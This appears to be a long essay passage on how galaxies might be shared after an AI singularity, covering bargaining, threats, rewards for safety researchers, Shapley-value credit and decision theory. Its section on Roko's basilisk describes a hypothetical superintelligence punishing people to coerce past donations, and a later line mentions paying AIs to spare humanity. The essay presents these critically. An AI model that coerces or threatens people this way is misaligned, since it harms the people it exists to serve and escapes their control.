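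The shared good also has to be worth having. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space empty as nature reserves. They might also prefer an agreement with fewer people. For example, someone who values a benefit to their country 100 times as much as one to the world would rather make an agreement with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

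### Trades between different moralities

People can also gain from trade when their goals differ. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik argued that groups with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from fighting over who takes everything. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most people want a pleasant, recognizable utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Two groups could also share the same galaxies. If one wanted bliss and the other wisdom, for example, they could create people who were both blissful and wise.

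Such trades work much less well between people who each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. If two people have one galaxy each, even a perfect compromise at most doubles what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require a use of a galaxy nearly ideal by 100 different standards. People who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist.

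Altruists would also be a minority among the people bargaining over distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist in the relevant sense, altruists would make up about 1 per cent of those who always want more resources. MacAskill still became more hopeful because of the arguments for trade and moral agreement. He used to expect the future, if humanity survives, to achieve on average less than 1 per cent of its potential value, and now says 5 to 10 per cent.

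### What blocks the deals

Each of the 1,000 owners would most like the other 999 to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs prevents this free-riding, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. The contract could instead take effect once 900 people sign, with each signer then paying one unit and anything beyond 900 units wasted. If each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of signing, one owner's signature has about a 4.2 per cent chance of deciding whether the contract takes effect. Since each owner gains 9 units if it does, signing brings an expected gain of 0.38 units. The expected cost is 0.53 units, because a signer has about a 53 per cent chance of having to pay, so a selfish owner stays out. Forethought finds that contracts like this usually fail in groups of thousands or more unless the gains are enormous.

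Advanced technology could make this worse. An owner who expected a deal could alter their mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Every other owner would have the same reason to do this, and the deal would fail. The organizers could announce in advance that they would include anyone who had ever cared, but owners might alter their minds before the announcement.

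Forethought's preferred solution is a government that taxes everyone and spends the money on shared goods that people vote for. That would make some people pay for things they don't value, which is what Hubinger's critic objected to. A majority with that much power could also ban things that matter enormously to a minority, and someone would have to enforce the agreement across galaxies.

Owners might also give to the shared good without a contract or a tax, through what is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain vast numbers of people, aliens and AIs who reason much as we do but whom we can never contact. On one disputed theory of rational choice, an owner who gives should take this as evidence that many of them are giving too, and count those gifts as a reason to give. Even a lone ruler could find this persuasive, but only if they accepted the theory and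 believed that enough distant minds reasoned the same way and cared about the same things.

Threats may be the most dangerous obstacle. A founder who doesn't care about suffering could threaten to fill a galaxy with suffering minds unless people who do care hand over their own galaxies. If a galaxy of suffering is 100 times as bad as a happy galaxy is good, carrying out such threats with 1 per cent of all resources would cancel the good done by the other 99 per cent.

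A badly designed negotiation could have the same effect without anyone making a threat. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg noticed this in a scheme where a randomly chosen person rules everything if talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. For the others, failure is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1 per cent the whole universe in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky accepts this as a decisive reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery. A law against threats would help more generally, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last.

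## Larger shares for those who helped

Suppose a safety researcher turned down $10 million in stock because the company was cutting corners, then spent five years on a method that kept its AI under human control. If galaxies were divided according to ownership, the researcher would get about 400 fewer galaxy shares for having refused the stock. An equal split would give the researcher two and a half shares, the same as a colleague who hid the results of a safety test. An AI that put every galaxy to its best use would have no reason to give either of them anything for what they had done.

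Hubinger's remaining rule, past social value, would set people's shares by how much good they did before the singularity. It appeals partly to desert, since it seems unfair to treat the researcher and the colleague alike, and partly to gratitude. If the method worked, eight billion people may owe the researcher their lives, and they could give the researcher 1,000 galaxy shares by giving up one twenty-millionth of what they have.

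The best argument for the rule may be that it would reward people for making AI safer, which none of the other rules does. But people might not act on the hope of a reward that nobody has promised.

Hubinger suspects that some mixture of this rule and the rule of most good would be the best of the simple options. The mixture could contain very little reward, because there are so many galaxies that a small fraction of them can be a good incentive. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the singularity, and a reward fund takes a tenth of all galaxies, which the winners then waste. The fund makes up for this loss if it raises the chance to 55.6 per cent, because 0.556 × 0.9 is about 0.5. A fund of one galaxy in 100,000 would have to raise the chance by only 0.0005 percentage points, and it could still give 20 galaxy shares each to 10,000 people.

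### From impact certificates to capped rewards

In the purest version, an aligned superintelligence works out how much good each person did and sets shares in proportion. This would reward safety far more than speed. Someone who cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saved two million galaxies on average, while a founder who brought the singularity forward by six months kept about one and a half galaxies within reach. If the founder's hurry raised the risk of extinction by that same hundredth of a point, the founder would owe two million galaxies. Arriving six months earlier could also have saved 30 million lives if the AI ended death immediately, since about 60 million people die each year.

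Impact certificates would let helpers collect their reward early. A researcher finishes a useful project, issues a certificate for the credit, and sells it for perhaps $20,000 to an investor who hopes that someone will later pay more for it. The people behind Impact Markets, a platform for trading certificates, considered payouts tied to milestones, such as humanity surviving the arrival of human-level AI and then surviving a year with it. The researcher would have money to live on now, but any galaxies later awarded for the work would go to the investor. If the founder bought certificates from a thousand researchers, the reward for their help would go to an owner instead of to them.

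*Plan A* would reserve a tenth for people who behaved altruistically, who may not be the ones who did the most good. The nurse might qualify, while a selfish founder whose AI saved everyone might not. A tenth is two billion galaxy shares. If one living person in ten qualified, each would get 2.5 shares on top of the 2.25 everyone would get from an equal split of the rest. If only 10,000 people qualified, each would get 200,000 extra shares.

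One of Hubinger's critics tentatively suggests capping rewards low enough that someone in the top percentile for helpfulness would get about as much as the person who saved the world.

### Did the helpers earn the galaxies?

Locke's argument that work creates ownership may give engineers a claim to the AI they built, but hardly to every galaxy it can reach. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste the juice.

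Nozick still defended private property, using a weaker version of Locke's condition. Roughly, people may take something unowned as long as nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned. His example was a medical researcher who creates a new drug and sells it only on their own terms. Nobody is worse off than if the drug didn't exist. A founder could make the same argument about galaxies that nobody would have reached without the founder's AI.

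But another company would probably have built a similar AI soon after. Nozick noticed this problem with patents and suggested they expire around the time someone else would have made the invention independently. Under this rule, a founder six months ahead of the nearest rival would get exclusive rights for six months, long enough for a probe to travel about an eighth of the way to the nearest star.

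Nozick's theory doesn't support a larger share for the safety researcher either. He rejected rules that match people's shares to their merit, because maintaining the match would mean constantly interfering with gifts and trades. He also denied that people can provide a benefit nobody asked for and then demand payment. In his example, neighbours take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker, and a person doesn't owe them a day at the microphone just because they enjoyed listening. The nurse never asked anyone to build a superintelligence or to make it safe. On Nozick's view, the nurse may give the researcher a galaxy out of gratitude, but nobody may take one from the nurse to reward the researcher.

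Maritime law is more generous to rescuers. Under the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, a crew that saves a ship in danger can claim a reward based partly on its skill, the risks it ran and the value of what it saved. The reward can't exceed that value, and people whose lives the crew saved owe nothing. Rescuers can lose some or all of the reward if their own fault made the rescue necessary.

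An AI company might easily be in that position. The AI Futures Project guesses in *AI 2040* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand where their race could lead and carry on anyway, perhaps because each thinks he is the lesser evil. If one of their companies builds a dangerous AI and then manages to control it, its claim to a reward resembles that of a captain who ran into a ship and then towed it to port. The company could reply that a competitor would have done more damage, which might be true, but the company would need to show it.

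### Being born in the right decade

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they are born into, and that even people's willingness to make an effort depends partly on luck. AI is an extreme case of luck determining who can contribute. About 93 per cent of the roughly 117 billion people ever born are already dead, and most of the living have never been near an AI company or had the training to work at one. If 100,000 people are ever in a position to affect how the singularity goes, that is one living person in 80,000.

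Nozick replied that whatever makes someone deserving need not itself be deserved "all the way down". A kidney donor did nothing to deserve two healthy kidneys, yet still deserves thanks. This argument seems right about thanks, but it's harder to accept as a justification for giving someone a million galaxies. Two people could be equally brave and work equally hard, one at an AI company and one at a village clinic, and the difference between their rewards would come entirely from where they worked.

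People who think contributors deserve larger shares also have to say what makes someone deserving. An engineer who worked 80-hour weeks on a useless method deserves a lot if effort counts, and nothing if only results do. The researcher who refused the stock has a third kind of claim, to compensation for a sacrifice. Only compensation has an obvious limit, the value of the refused stock, which at $25,000 per share is 400 galaxy shares.

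Market rewards are no better a guide to how large a reward for results should be. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created. At that rate, someone who saved the whole reachable universe would get 440 million galaxy shares, 110 times the founder's four million.

Rawls held that if a society announces in advance that it will pay for a service, people who then provide it are entitled to the money, even though they are no more deserving than anyone else. He also accepted inequalities that benefit the people who are worst off. A bonus that made the nurse more likely to survive could meet that test, provided a smaller bonus wouldn't work as well. These arguments support a modest fund with published rules much better than they support dividing resources at the end according to what each person's life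 was worth.

### Taxpayers, dead scientists and people who wrote online

Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the perceptron in the late 1950s, died in 1971, so he can't receive a share. His share could go to his relatives, but then they would be rewarded for work they didn't do. If it went to today's engineers instead, they would get his reward as well as their own.

Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found the field of AI, estimated in 2000 that about 90 per cent of income in rich countries comes from what he called social capital, mainly inherited knowledge and institutions. If the same is true of the wealth from a singularity, all the living people who helped bring it about have together earned at most a tenth of it. No one in particular has a claim to the rest, so one natural way to divide it is equally.

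Taxpayers funded the Navy, which makes them a bit like investors who were forced to invest. A return in proportion to tax paid would go mostly to the rich, while an equal payment to every American would leave out a nurse in India. Private investors chose to take a risk, but they got stock in return, so a further reward would pay them twice. Donors who funded safety research have a better claim because they got no stock.

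Then there are the people whose writing trained the models. The nurse who once posted medical advice on a public forum wrote it to help a stranger and lost nothing when a company copied it. But the company didn't ask, and it couldn't have built the model without a great many posts like that one. Deleting the nurse's post would make no noticeable difference to the model, while deleting everybody's would leave almost nothing to train on. (The AI systems that did much of the research may have claims as well, which raise problems of their own.)

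### A funder and two teams

Contributions are hard to measure even with three participants. Suppose a safety project needs a funder and at least one of two equally good teams, and it succeeds with all three taking part. Without the funder, it would have failed, but if either team had dropped out, the other could have done the work. Crediting each participant only for what would have failed without them therefore gives the funder all the credit and the teams none, even though the project needed at least one team.

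The same method gives out too much credit if there is only one team. The funder and the team are then both indispensable, so each gets 100 per cent of the credit, and together they can claim twice as many galaxies as exist.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a measure of credit that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. A participant's Shapley value is the amount their arrival adds, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could arrive one at a time. A funder and two teams, for example, could arrive in six orders.

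| Order of arrival | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Funder, Team A, Team B | Team A |
| Funder, Team B, Team A | Team B |
| Team A, funder, Team B | Funder |
| Team B, funder, Team A | Funder |
| Team A, Team B, funder | Funder |
| Team B, Team A, funder | Funder |

The funder gets the credit in four orders out of six and each team in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For any number of participants *n*, the value for participant *i* is

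sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *s* is the number of people in the group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is what that group could achieve by itself. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the people in *S* have arrived before *i*. The second is how much *i* adds to what they could achieve.

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, interchangeable participants get the same, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credits for each. Participants are interchangeable if they add the same value, even if they differ in other ways. In *Shapley values an introductory example*, two card players with different cards get equal credit because they contribute equally to the team's score. Sempere gives the example of Newton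 and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Neither was indispensable, and each gets half the credit.

The Shapley value can also be used to divide blame. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a harmful language model, and the first release is enough to cause all the damage. Each person can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the responsibility. By the same reasoning, a founder who took part in a dangerous race would bear some of the blame even if nine rivals would have raced anyway.

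### Where the Shapley value goes wrong

The funder's two-thirds may look high, and it would rise if more teams were available. With *n* interchangeable teams, the funder gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the credit, since the funder completes the project in every order except those in which the funder arrives first. With seven teams, that is 87.5 per cent. If there were two possible funders and one team, the team would get two-thirds. A team that did exactly the same work could therefore get a sixth of the credit or two-thirds, depending on who else was available. That may be a reasonable guide to bargaining power, but it is an odd measure of what the team deserves.

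Participants can also raise their shares by splitting or merging. If the funder splits into two foundations, each with half the necessary money, each foundation gets 5/12 of the credit. Their combined share is 5/6, up from the funder's 2/3, and each team's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12. If the teams merge instead, their combined share rises from a third to half. Sempere finds a similar effect in a vaccination campaign where a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations. The charity gets credit for 250,000 if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

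The number of groups to consider also grows very fast. With 300 participants there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sampling random orders gives a decent approximation, so this may not be much of a problem for a superintelligence. A bigger problem is that nearly all those groups never existed. Somebody would have to say how the singularity would have gone with Google DeepMind and Anthropic but without OpenAI, and there may be no definite answer.

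Training data is easier in this respect, because a company can leave out some of the data, train the model again and see what changes. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou described a way to estimate Shapley values for individual pieces of data. The number of galaxies that writers of the data would get depends mostly on how much of the credit goes to data. If a billion people wrote it, the average writer gets ten galaxy shares if data receives half the credit, and a fifth of a share if it receives 1 per cent. Roughly two billion people who have never been online would get nothing either way.

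Rewarding people by Shapley value can improve their choices. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both get full credit for whatever would have failed without them, each prefers 15 to 10, so they choose the joint project and produce 15 units in total. With Shapley credit, each gets only 7.5 for the joint project, so they choose the separate ones and produce 20.

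But if Bob has already paid his half of the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. Under Shapley credit, she would still get only 7.5 for completing it, even though that is the better option. A researcher working for such a reward might abandon a nearly finished safety project to start a less valuable one. One fix is to treat commitments others have already made as given. Alice would then get the full 15 for completing the project, but Bob would wish he had waited for her to go first.

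### A 10 per cent chance of being the hero

Even a perfect measure of past contributions could encourage people to be reckless. One of Hubinger's critics describes a person choosing between two plans. Under the first, this person has a 10 per cent chance of saving the world, and otherwise everyone dies. Under the second, somebody else has a 15 per cent chance of saving it, and otherwise everyone dies.

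The second plan is better for everyone, and this person is more likely to survive it. But suppose whoever saves the world gets 1,000 galaxy shares and other people get 2.5. The first plan then brings the person 100 shares on average (0.10 × 1,000) and the second brings 0.375 (0.15 × 2.5). A reward scheme could deter people from choosing the first plan by penalizing failure, but if that plan failed, nobody would be left to penalize.

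A selfish person who values galaxies in proportion to their number would prefer the first plan even if the prize were far smaller than 1,000 shares. Survival is one and a half times as likely under the second plan, so the prize only has to exceed one and a half times the ordinary amount, or 3.75 shares.

A huge prize is much less tempting to someone who values each extra galaxy less than the one before. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for equal shares, an ordinary portion is worth 13.6 points and the founder's four million galaxy shares are worth 19.8. If death counts as zero, the first plan is worth 1.98 points and the second is worth 2.04. (Zero on that scale is a very long life on two-thirds of Jupiter. Death is presumably worse than that, which makes the first plan even less attractive.) A huge prize would therefore mainly attract people who value each extra galaxy about as much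 as the last, and they are probably the people least suited to make this choice.

### Three attempts at a repair

The natural response is to judge people by the expected value of their choices, so that luck doesn't count. The first plan cut everyone's chance of survival by five percentage points, so whoever chose it would deserve a penalty even if it worked.

It is hard to decide which probabilities to use. For example, the risky plan might have been to train a new kind of AI and see what happened. Most of the uncertainty was about whether the design was sound. The plan would nearly always have worked if it was and nearly always failed if it wasn't. Anyone who survived to judge the gamble would know that the design was probably sound, and could conclude that the gambler never took much of a risk. A fair judge would have to set this knowledge aside and ask which probabilities the gambler's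 evidence justified at the time. Using the gambler's sincere beliefs instead would reward overconfidence.

A founder who expected this kind of judgment might avoid running a safety test in case it gave a worrying result. The judge could hold founders responsible for what they should have found out, but would then have to decide how much testing a careful company would have done. AI companies and their critics already disagree about that.

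Another proposal is to shrink the shares of reckless people. Everyone starts with one unit, and someone whose actions kill everyone in two-thirds of possible futures keeps only a third of it. Hubinger's critic had said that if only incentives mattered, it was hard to see how to avoid some chance of a hell for people who had been reckless with AI. Under this proposal, nobody's share can fall below zero, because the person who made it thinks nobody should ever work out how to make someone else's existence as bad as possible, for any reason.

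A floor at zero limits what people can lose, so gambling can still be worthwhile if large rewards are available. An even chance of 1,000 galaxy shares or nothing is worth 500 on average, far more than a safe 2.5. Impact certificates have the same problem, because their price can't fall below zero however much harm the project does. Without large rewards, people have no selfish reason to do more than avoid causing harm. Counting a failure to save the world as destroying it would give them one, but then almost everyone, including the nurse, would lose almost everything. And someone who gambled on an unknown design that turned out to be sound would keep nearly a full share, because they destroyed hardly any possible futures.

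The critic's suggestion of a low cap makes gambling less attractive. A cap of 3.75 galaxy shares would be just low enough to remove the temptation in the example, but it would also discourage people from making large sacrifices. Suppose a whistleblower could make everyone else slightly safer at a one-in-three risk of being murdered. With a reward of 3.75 shares, the whistleblower can expect 2.5 on average, the same as for staying at home. The gambler and the whistleblower both give up a third of their chance of being alive to collect, so the two choices look the same to a selfish person, and no cap can encourage one without encouraging the other. To reward only the whistleblower, someone would have to determine who had put other people in danger, which again depends on probabilities.

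### Gaming the score

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* calls rewards for altruists unusually easy to game. A company could publish its successful safety tests and delay the others. Researchers might keep promising ideas from colleagues until they were sure of getting credit. A superintelligence that could read everyone's old messages would catch some of this, but people who expected it to look would write their messages accordingly. Vague criteria would be harder to exploit, but also harder for honest people to follow.

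Another problem with *Plan A*'s version is that someone who helps only to get galaxies hasn't behaved altruistically. If the judges can tell what people's motives were, those who respond to the incentive disqualify themselves, and the tenth goes to people who would have helped anyway. If the judges can't tell, some of it goes to people who pretended to be altruistic.

Hubinger's main objection is that people who did a lot of good in the past may stop doing so. Saving the world might take someone ten years of excellent work while answerable to colleagues, employers and courts. That is weak evidence of what the same person would do with a million galaxies over billions of years, with nobody able to object. Past helpers are probably still a safer choice than people who were merely rich, but the outcome would again depend heavily on the character of a few people.

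This objection is much weaker against small rewards. If 10,000 helpers each got 20 galaxy shares and used them terribly, they would spoil one galaxy in 100,000, although any minds they mistreated there would still need protection. The reward could also be first choice of galaxies instead of extra territory. Most galaxies are too far away to send anything home from, so choosing first would be worth something to anyone who wanted to stay in touch. The safety researcher could pick the best nearby galaxies and still have only two and a half shares.

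## Can a reward settled afterwards influence people now?

A reward for the safety researcher would arrive after the danger had passed. By then, giving the researcher a few hundred galaxy shares can't make the past any safer, and whoever holds the galaxies could keep them. If the researcher can foresee this, the hope of a reward is no reason to turn down the stock, and rewarding past social value loses its main advantage over the other rules.

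People often work for rewards they expect to get years later, so it wouldn't be odd for a researcher to do the same. It is harder to explain why whoever holds the galaxies by then would give them up for something that has already happened.

### Should the payer pay?

Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among academics who study decisions, people should compare their options by what each would cause. Handing over the reward would make the researcher richer and the giver poorer. So under this theory, the giver should keep the galaxies unless they are grateful or have a reputation to protect.

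Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, takes account of the fact that other people may have predicted a decision by working through the same reasoning. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that someone who follows it asks what would happen if an option were the right choice according to the theory, rather than what would happen if they chose it. A researcher who understood the payer would have known which choice was right, and would have taken the stock if it was keeping the galaxies or developed the method if it was paying. So the payer should compare a world with the method, minus the reward, to a world without the method.

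Suppose the method raises humanity's chance of survival from 50 per cent by one in a million. With 20 billion galaxy shares at stake, that increase is worth 20,000 shares on average. A reward of 200 shares is given only if people survive, so it uses up about 100 shares on average. Even if the researcher would probably have done the work anyway, a policy of giving such rewards is worthwhile if it made them at least half a percentage point more likely to do it.

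Derek Parfit invented a case with the same structure. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert, who can pay for a lift only after reaching a cash machine in town. The driver is good at reading faces and won't rescue anyone who would refuse to pay on arrival. A traveller who reasons causally would see no point in paying once safe, so the driver leaves them to die. The driver rescues a traveller who follows functional decision theory, because that traveller will pay. After the singularity, whoever would pay the reward is in the position of the traveller at the cash machine, and the researcher is in the position of the driver who has already given the lift.

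But the traveller at the cash machine knows that the rescue has already happened. Wei Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, is puzzled that someone who cares only about the real world should let an earlier self overrule a later self who knows more about which world is real. Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, and no longer fully endorses it. Anthony DiGiovanni, who rejects the theory, argues that the later self would be better off not paying, even though the earlier self had good reason to want a binding commitment. If those who control the galaxies after a singularity agree with DiGiovanni, they can accept that a policy of rewarding early contributors would have been excellent and still keep the galaxies for themselves.

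The researcher also knows far less about the payer than the driver knew about the traveller, because the driver could look at the traveller's face, while the payer may be an AI that nobody has built yet. If the researcher's guess about the payer has no connection with how the payer actually reasons, paying can't have encouraged the researcher, and functional decision theory recommends the same choice as causal decision theory.

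A payer following functional decision theory gains nothing by rewarding someone who was certain to help anyway. Under this theory, altruists therefore have a weaker claim to a reward than people who helped for the money. A researcher who refused the stock purely out of conscience would have to rely on the payer's gratitude.

### Kwa, Habryka and Wei Dai

Thomas Kwa asked what responsible retirement planning would look like if property rights might not survive the arrival of very capable AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that if things go well, many people will want to reward those who helped, and that he expects to spend some of his own resources on doing so. He wouldn't worry much about leaving a record, because a superintelligent civilization should be good at finding out who did what. It might do this by simulating the past, although people in a detailed simulation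 could suffer. Habryka thinks a little suffering would be acceptable for a better future, but he isn't certain and expects to be much wiser before he has to decide.

Kwa was pessimistic. For the incentive to work, he argued, the people giving rewards and the people hoping for them would both have to believe in the practice as they now believe in property rights. He would have felt better if an AI company, a state or anyone else likely to control much of the universe had ever mentioned it. (The tenth that *Plan A* would reserve for altruists is at least a published proposal, but the AI Futures Project has no galaxies to give away.)

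Habryka thinks most people already reject purely causal reasoning, since they would find it mildly sociopathic for an employer to refuse to reward excellent work because it was a one-off. Kwa replied that employers have reputations to protect, so their dealings with staff are never really one-off. Another participant had never heard of a workplace that rewarded good work after the employee had left. Rewarding people after the singularity looks more like rewarding a departed employee, since nobody will need to recruit safety researchers for another singularity.

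Habryka also compared a future civilization that ruled out retroactive incentives to one that didn't believe in evolution. He expects much smarter people to avoid both mistakes. Wei Dai thought this was far too confident, because intelligence doesn't guarantee competence in philosophy. Even if pure causal decision theory is wrong, the correct theory might imply that later rewards give people living before the singularity practically no incentive. Nobody can calculate what functional or updateless decision theory implies for dealings between a human and a superintelligence, partly because nobody has yet turned these theories into exact mathematics.

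Habryka accepted that this was possible but thought it pretty unlikely. He eventually put the chance at about 70 per cent that a civilization that comes through the singularity well will spend a decent amount of resources on aligning incentives retroactively.

That number seems high if the payers need to be persuaded by decision theory, but more reasonable if gratitude is enough. Habryka thinks people's intuitions about honours are a better guide than the history of financial rewards. The number also doesn't specify what a decent amount is, which matters a lot to someone deciding whether to give up $10 million in stock.

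### What Kwa would count as a serious offer

Kwa did name an amount. He wanted to hear of at least 10⁻⁸ of the reachable universe's resources, a hundred-millionth, for each "microdoom" averted. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of doom. With 20 billion galaxy shares available, averting one would earn 200 shares. (On the count of 4 billion galaxies in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, it would earn 40 galaxies.)

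| Reduction in the risk of doom | Reward in galaxy shares |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 200 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 20,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 2 million |
| From certain doom to complete safety | 200 million |

The last row, 1 per cent of everything, is the most the scheme could give away, provided the judges don't give two people full credit for the same reduction. The reward rate is also 1 per cent of the value saved, less than half the 2.2 per cent that Nordhaus estimates innovators keep.

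At $25,000 per galaxy share, 200 shares correspond to $5 million in assets today. If payment were certain, the researcher who gave up $10 million in stock would have to avert two microdooms to break even. To match the founder's four million galaxy shares, someone would have to cut the risk by two percentage points.

Kwa also proposed a test to Habryka. Kwa would sell shares in his future prizes now to anyone who thought they would come to at least 1 per cent of the good he does. He worried that no sale would go through, because people have such good uses for their money today. That would limit how much even a real reward in the distant future could help a researcher who needs money now.

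### Palaces, vaccines and a false alarm

Kwa also based his pessimism on history, quoting a list of examples from the AI model Claude in which societies honoured scientists and reformers with statues and prizes but seldom with large sums of money. Another participant pointed out that victorious generals have often received wealth and titles. After the Duke of Marlborough won the Battle of Blenheim in 1704, Queen Anne gave him an estate and the government began paying for a palace there. The payments stopped in 1712, after he had fallen from favour, and his family had to finish the palace at its own expense.

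Edward Jenner is a closer precedent for the safety researcher. He published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798, and doctors soon adopted it. Parliament had promised him nothing, but it voted him £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807.

Two men who may have prevented a nuclear war got much less. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, gave awards of $50,000 for these acts in 2017 and 2018. Both men had died by then, so the money went to their families.

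The world has $500 trillion in assets, and $50,000 is one ten-billionth of that. Kwa's rate would pay 100 times that fraction for averting a single microdoom, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A nuclear war might not have killed everyone, but Arkhipov and Petrov probably each averted more than one microdoom.

Governments have made some large payments for events long past, mostly to people they had wronged. Under the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, the United States paid $20,000 each to about 82,000 Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War. The payments began in 1990, after years of campaigning by former internees. People who rescued Jews during the Holocaust have mostly received honours instead. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognized more than 28,000 of them, each with a medal and a certificate.

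These precedents may understate how willing people who own galaxies would be to fund a reward. A fund of 1 per cent would reduce the nurse's two and a half galaxy shares to 2.475, a loss that someone who wants one long life would never notice. Parliament, by contrast, had to find Jenner's money while Britain was fighting Napoleon. However, governments have usually rewarded generals and inventors partly to encourage the next ones, and that motive would largely disappear after the singularity.

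### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied the same idea to punishment, suggesting that a well-meaning superintelligence might punish people who had known about the risk of extinction but hadn't given all their disposable income to reduce it. Fear of this punishment would have led people to donate more, making a good outcome more likely. The AI would mainly punish people who had thought about the argument, because only they could have foreseen the threat and responded to it. Roko meant this as a warning against building an AI that acts on coherent extrapolated volition.

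The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading it was supposed to put people in danger. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. This made the argument famous and convinced many outsiders that the forum's users believed it, although most users had rejected it.

Critics objected that once the AI existed, torturing people for their past choices would waste resources and change nothing. The same causal argument applies to paying the researcher. Functional decision theory might overcome it in both cases, but only if people today knew a great deal about how the future AI would reason. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even if they tried. A commenter in *worrying less about acausal extortion* adds that understanding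 a decision theory, even very deeply, is different from using it to make decisions.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a blackmailer would most like people to believe the threat without having to carry it out. Similarly, a payer would most like the researcher to have believed in the reward and done the work without ever claiming it. So these objections count against rewards as much as against punishments, at least when the case for rewards rests on decision theory alone.

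Rewards have other advantages over threats, though. Thanking people who helped is an ordinary part of the human values that the AI was supposed to serve, while torturing people for keeping some of their income would violate those values. Ignoring all threats is also a good defence against them, because then nobody gains by making one, whereas people who ignored all offers would only miss out on rewards.

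Whether a reward is an offer or a threat depends partly on what people would have had without it. If a reward fund took 99 per cent of all galaxies, the nurse would be left with a fortieth of a galaxy share, and people might help mainly because they feared ending up like the nurse. Kwa's 1 per cent fund is far too small to have that effect.

### If somebody promised now

Kwa thinks the comparison with employers would work better if the US government had already announced that it would award galaxies for doing a lot of good. Under causal decision theory, an AI company has a reason to make such a promise, because the promise could attract help now. But it has a reason to keep the promise only if breaking it would harm the company, for example by losing the trust of people it still has to deal with.

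A promise can affect what people do even if it isn't completely reliable. Suppose the researcher could earn 2,000 galaxy shares at Kwa's rate by averting ten microdooms, while the stock would certainly bring 400 if humanity survived. A selfish researcher would need more than a 20 per cent chance of payment to prefer the safety work. If a public promise raised that chance from 10 per cent to 30, the expected reward would rise from 200 shares to 600, enough to change the decision.

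Wei Dai doubts that anything people do today could bind them after the singularity. David Matolcsi had proposed promising AIs a payment for sparing humanity. He agreed that the promise wouldn't literally be binding, but compared it to a child solemnly promising to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures if they grow up rich, which he thinks the adult would usually do. Wei Dai replied that rich adults hardly miss the money because they have already bought most of what they want, whereas a future utilitarian could put every galaxy to equally good use, so giving up 200 of them would mean losing 200 galaxies' worth of good.

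People have often kept promises of this kind late and only in part. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison's clock met the standard in the 1760s, but officials paid him half and kept adding conditions. He got most of the rest in 1773, aged 80, after appealing to the king. In 1780 the American Congress promised half pay for life to officers who served until the end of the Revolutionary War. In 1783 it replaced that promise with certificates worth five years' full pay, which many officers sold for a fraction of their face value. Congress granted full pay for life in 1828, when most of the officers were dead. Still, the promises gave Harrison and the officers something definite to demand.

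The funder may also disappear. According to *retroactive funding for alignment*, the team behind Impact Markets spent about two years trying to set up retroactive payments, but could find no funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founders had been major donors to AI safety. The team had also considered a chain of funders, in which the first pays the researcher after a year or so and later sells the claim to another who is willing to wait longer. The researcher would then need to trust only the first funder, but the last funder would still have to believe that the promised galaxies would be delivered.

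Who makes the promise also matters. If five companies are equally likely to end up in control, a promise from only one of them has at most a one-in-five chance of being kept. All five could instead make the same promise, and only the company that ended up in control would have to keep it.

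## Would anyone's claim be respected?

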